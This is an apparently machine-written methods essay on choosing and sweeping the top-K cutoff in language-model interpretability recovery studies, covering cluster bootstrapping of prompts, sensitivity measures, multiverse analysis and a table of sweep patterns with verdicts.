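The upper limit on K depends on the size of the candidate set. One option is to stop at the K where the null score reaches a level fixed in advance, such as 5%. Under uniform chance, that would allow K = 50 when the candidates are the whole numbers below 1,000, but only K = 1 when they are 20 object names. For a full vocabulary of 50,000, it would allow K = 2,500, which is far too high because common words so often fill the top-K lists. The limit should therefore be based on the measured null score instead of uniform chance.

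A useful range also includes cutoffs at which scores are well away from 0% and 100%, so that differences between layers are visible. Researchers need some data to find these cutoffs, but they also need to fix the range before the main analysis. They can do both by running a pilot on a few dozen prompts and leaving those prompts out of the main analysis.

These limits may leave no suitable cutoff. With 20 candidates and three targets per list, the lower limit is K = 3, where a given target already has a 15% chance of being on the list under uniform chance. Such a study should probably report the ranks themselves, or require all three targets to be on the list, which happens by chance less than 0.1% of the time at K = 3.

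### Resampling whole prompts

The bootstrap estimates uncertainty by reusing the data. Researchers draw a new sample of the same size from their data, with replacement, so some items appear more than once and others not at all. They recompute the result on that sample, repeat both steps a few thousand times, and take the middle 95% of the results as an interval.

It matters what they draw. Five words from the same question share a context, and a model that handles the question badly may fail on all five. Drawing single words treats them as independent and makes the interval too narrow. If each prompt has m targets, and r is the correlation between hits on targets in the same prompt, the standard error should be larger by a factor of:

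√(1 + (m − 1) × r)

With five targets per prompt and a correlation of 0.3, the factor is 1.48. Resampling whole prompts accounts for this automatically. For example, *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance* (2026) had 100 prompts with 100 model responses each. It drew 100 prompts 2,000 times, keeping all the responses to each prompt together.

The difference between resampling whole groups and resampling single comparisons can be modest. *What Proves You Wrong* (2026) ranked four language models on their research ideas using 1,200 comparisons, six from each of 200 sets of papers. Resampling whole groups of six made the intervals 11–27% wider than resampling single comparisons, and the most common ranking was the same either way.

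The choice of what to resample can also change the conclusion. *Commutator Memory* (2026), a study of reading and steering language models, ran 30 trials for each of six pairs, ten under each of three random seeds. All six intervals excluded zero when it resampled individual trials, but only three did when it resampled seeds.

However, three groups are too few for a reliable interval. For an average over three equal groups, the lowest possible result comes from drawing the lowest group three times, which happens with probability 1/27, or 3.7%. This is more than the 2.5% that the interval cuts off at each end, so the "95% interval" runs from the lowest group's average to the highest group's. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) had a similar problem because its prompts came from only three or four sentence templates. It reported two intervals, one from resampling templates and then items within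 them, and one from resampling items alone. A recovery study that builds thousands of prompts from three templates should also report both intervals, or use more templates.

*Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) compares the cluster bootstrap with the hierarchical bootstrap. The cluster bootstrap draws whole groups and keeps everything in them. The hierarchical bootstrap draws groups and then draws again within each group, which gives wider intervals. The cluster bootstrap is usually enough for a recovery score, because the words of a prompt determine its targets.

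Each time researchers draw a prompt, they should include its ranks at every layer. They can then compute the gap between two layers in every round, and prompts that are hard at both layers won't inflate the gap's uncertainty. *Right, Wrong, or Unfinished* (2026), which studies how models perform under limits on answer length, does the equivalent by keeping together all the settings it tested for each question.

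The same paper notes that its 95% bands are pointwise, meaning that each covers only one point on a curve. With six independent 95% intervals, there would be a 26% chance that at least one misses the true value. The risk is lower for R(K) because scores at neighbouring cutoffs are strongly related, but it is still above 5%. To get a band for all the cutoffs together, researchers can record, for each round, the largest distance at any K between that round's gap and the original gap. They then extend the band above and below the original curve by the 95th percentile of those distances.

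### Measuring how much a setting matters

Yang and colleagues judged the effect of K by eye. Three other papers from 2026 measured how a setting called k affected their results. Their k is never the cutoff of a recovery score, but their methods and problems also apply to such a cutoff.

Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026), in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, used sparse autoencoders to compare a noun such as "shovel" with a longer phrase such as "yellow shovel". Their k is the number of added adjectives, from one to five. Many of the units that were active for the noun alone were inactive in the longer phrase, and the researchers measured how many of these lost units had been active in earlier layers. They plotted this share for k = 1 and checked whether the choice mattered:

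sensitivity = average over layers of (highest value at any k − lowest value at any k)

They found the sensitivity "moderately small" compared with the trends across layers. This is the right comparison because a 5-point range matters much more for a 6-point trend than for a 50-point one.

This formula needs two changes for a recovery score. Raw scores rise with K by definition, so their range is of little use for judging whether the trend changes. In the ten-target example, the score varies by 10 points at layer 8 and by 90 at layer 12 between K = 1 and K = 20. The average of these two ranges, 50, doesn't show that the curves cross. The gap between the layers is more informative because it goes from −30 to +50, and the change of sign shows that the order has reversed.

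Averaging the range over layers can also hide large variation in a few of them. If the value varies by 2 points in 30 layers and by 40 points in two others, the average range is only 4.4 points. Reporting the largest range as well would reveal this.

Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *I May Not Have Articulated Myself Clearly*, looked for signs that a model is going wrong partway through a problem. At each step, they measured how much the model's next-token probabilities had changed since the previous step and how widely they were spread, using only the k most likely tokens. They used the peak of this signal to predict wrong answers. They measured success by the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer has a higher peak than a randomly chosen right one, which is 0.5 for a useless signal.

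On 300 maths problems, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct's result was 0.626 at k = 10, 0.635 at k = 20 and 0.657 at k = 50. All three figures came from the same saved top-50 lists, so only k differed. Chen and colleagues conclude that the signal weakens when k is very small. This is plausible, but the model solved only about 37 problems, and the 95% interval at k = 50 runs from 0.553 to 0.756. A better test would be to resample the problems repeatedly and recompute the difference between k = 10 and k = 50 each time.

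The larger test used 1,319 problems and six models. Between k = 20 and k = 100, no model's result changed by more than 0.012, and the six models ranked in the same order at k = 20, 50 and 100. This is strong evidence that the results are stable over that range, but the test did not include k = 10, where the signal had been weakest.

*Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) counted the sparse autoencoder units in GPT-2 Small that respond to a single word. Among other conditions, one word and its variants had to make up at least 60% of the k tokens that activate a unit most strongly.

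| k | Units that qualify | Source of the token lists |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 219 | New export |
| 7 | 171 | New export |
| 10 | 164 | New export |
| 20 | 364 | Original export |

The count falls and then more than doubles across these four values. Cho and colleagues warn that the last value is "not on a common scale" with the rest, because it comes from a different export of the data. The sweep therefore does not test k = 20, the setting used for the paper's main results. Cutting the original 20-token lists to their first 5, 7 and 10 entries would have produced comparable counts.

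Rounding also makes the 60% rule stricter at k = 7 than at k = 5, which may account for part of the drop from 219 to 171. At k = 5, a unit needs three matching tokens, which is exactly 60%, but at k = 7 it needs five, or 71%. A recovery study has the same problem if it requires a fixed share of a name's tokens to be in the top K, because names vary in length.

### Patterns and verdicts

The table lists common results of a sweep and what to conclude from each.

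| As K grows | Usual reason | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Every score rises and the layers keep their order | R(K) can't fall | The order holds over the range tested. The rise itself is not a finding. |
| The gap shrinks as both scores approach 100% | The stronger layer has little room to rise | The order holds. Check the log-odds before claiming that the weaker layer catches up. |
| The onset layer moves earlier | Ranks improve gradually with depth | Report the onset together with its K, or give the range of onsets. |
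| The null score follows the same trend as the real score | Common words or extra positions produce the hits | The trend is not evidence about the targets. |
| The curves cross, with a clear lead on each side | One layer is exact for a few targets and the other is close for most | Neither layer is better overall. Report both sides of the crossing. |
| The curves cross, but the leads are within sampling error | Chance, or a difference too small to detect | The order is unresolved. Test more prompts. |

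Kimi's shrinking lead over DeepSeek in two-fact addition fits the second row, but DeepSeek's decline with longer filler, which is absent at K = 10, does not. The claim about DeepSeek should be kept but stated with its cutoff, as "longer filler makes the number less likely to rank first."

Several patterns can occur together. For example, as K increases, the onset may move to an earlier layer partly because ranks improve gradually and partly because the null score has passed the onset threshold in early layers. Subtracting the null score before finding the onset separates the two causes. If the onset still moves, gradual improvement is the more likely explanation.

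### Reporting every reasonable analysis

Sweeping K is a small example of what psychologists call a multiverse analysis. *Increasing Transparency Through a Multiverse Analysis* (Steegen et al., 2016) points out that researchers can process the same raw data in many reasonable ways, each of which may give a different result, and recommends running the analysis on every version. In a recovery study, six cutoffs, two readouts, two rules for pooling positions and two candidate lists would make 48 analyses.

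The main reason to report results across the full set of cutoffs is that nobody has a strong reason to prefer one. Short and colleagues (2026) observe in *Multicurious* that analytic choices are often defensible but rarely rest on strong theory, and K = 5 is a good example. Reporting the full set stops researchers from picking the most favourable cutoff, even unintentionally, and lets readers see where a claim fails.

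It can also reveal analyses that don't work at all. *Making Uncertainty Visible* (2026) reanalysed studies in computational social science with choices registered in advance, and found computational problems to be much more common than the literature suggests. A recovery study should likewise report the settings that fail, such as a cutoff too small to fit all the targets.

Researchers can still decide which analyses to include. *Crowdsourcing Multiverse Analyses to Explore the Impact of Different Data-Processing and Analysis Decisions* (2025) acknowledges this problem and addresses it by involving other people in the choice. *Agentic Path Maps* (2026) warns that including too many alternatives, or poorly justified ones, can hide a real effect. For example, if 40 of the 48 analyses use cutoffs where every layer scores near 0% or 100%, a real difference in the other eight will look like an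 exception. The limits on K described above can exclude such cutoffs before researchers see the results.

A more serious limit is that agreement among analyses proves little if they share a flaw. Yang and colleagues used the same pooled score at all six values of K, so stray matches elsewhere in the text could have produced their result at every cutoff. Only their separate check, which counted a word at its own letters, could rule this out.

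Chen and colleagues compared answers in which the instability signal peaked early with those in which it peaked late, using nine pairs of thresholds for "early" and "late". The early group was more accurate every time, by 23 to 41 points. But the nine comparisons share a weakness, because they all use the same 100 answers. The late group has 19, 14 or 8 answers depending on the threshold, and each smaller group is part of the larger ones. The nine results are therefore closer to one piece of evidence than to nine.

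Researchers have to vary something other than K to find a flaw of this kind. When Yang and colleagues also split their targets by length, the ranking of the models changed.

| Length of the target | Gemma | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 characters | 83% | 86% | 89% |
| 3 characters | 90% | 76% | 83% |
| 4 characters | 91% | 63% | 75% |
| 5 or more characters | 82% | 39% | 72% |

In these peak recovery scores, Gemma ranks last for two-character targets and first for all longer ones, while Qwen falls from second to last. The ranking of the three models therefore depends on the mix of word lengths in the questions, and a sweep over K with a fixed mix would not have shown this.
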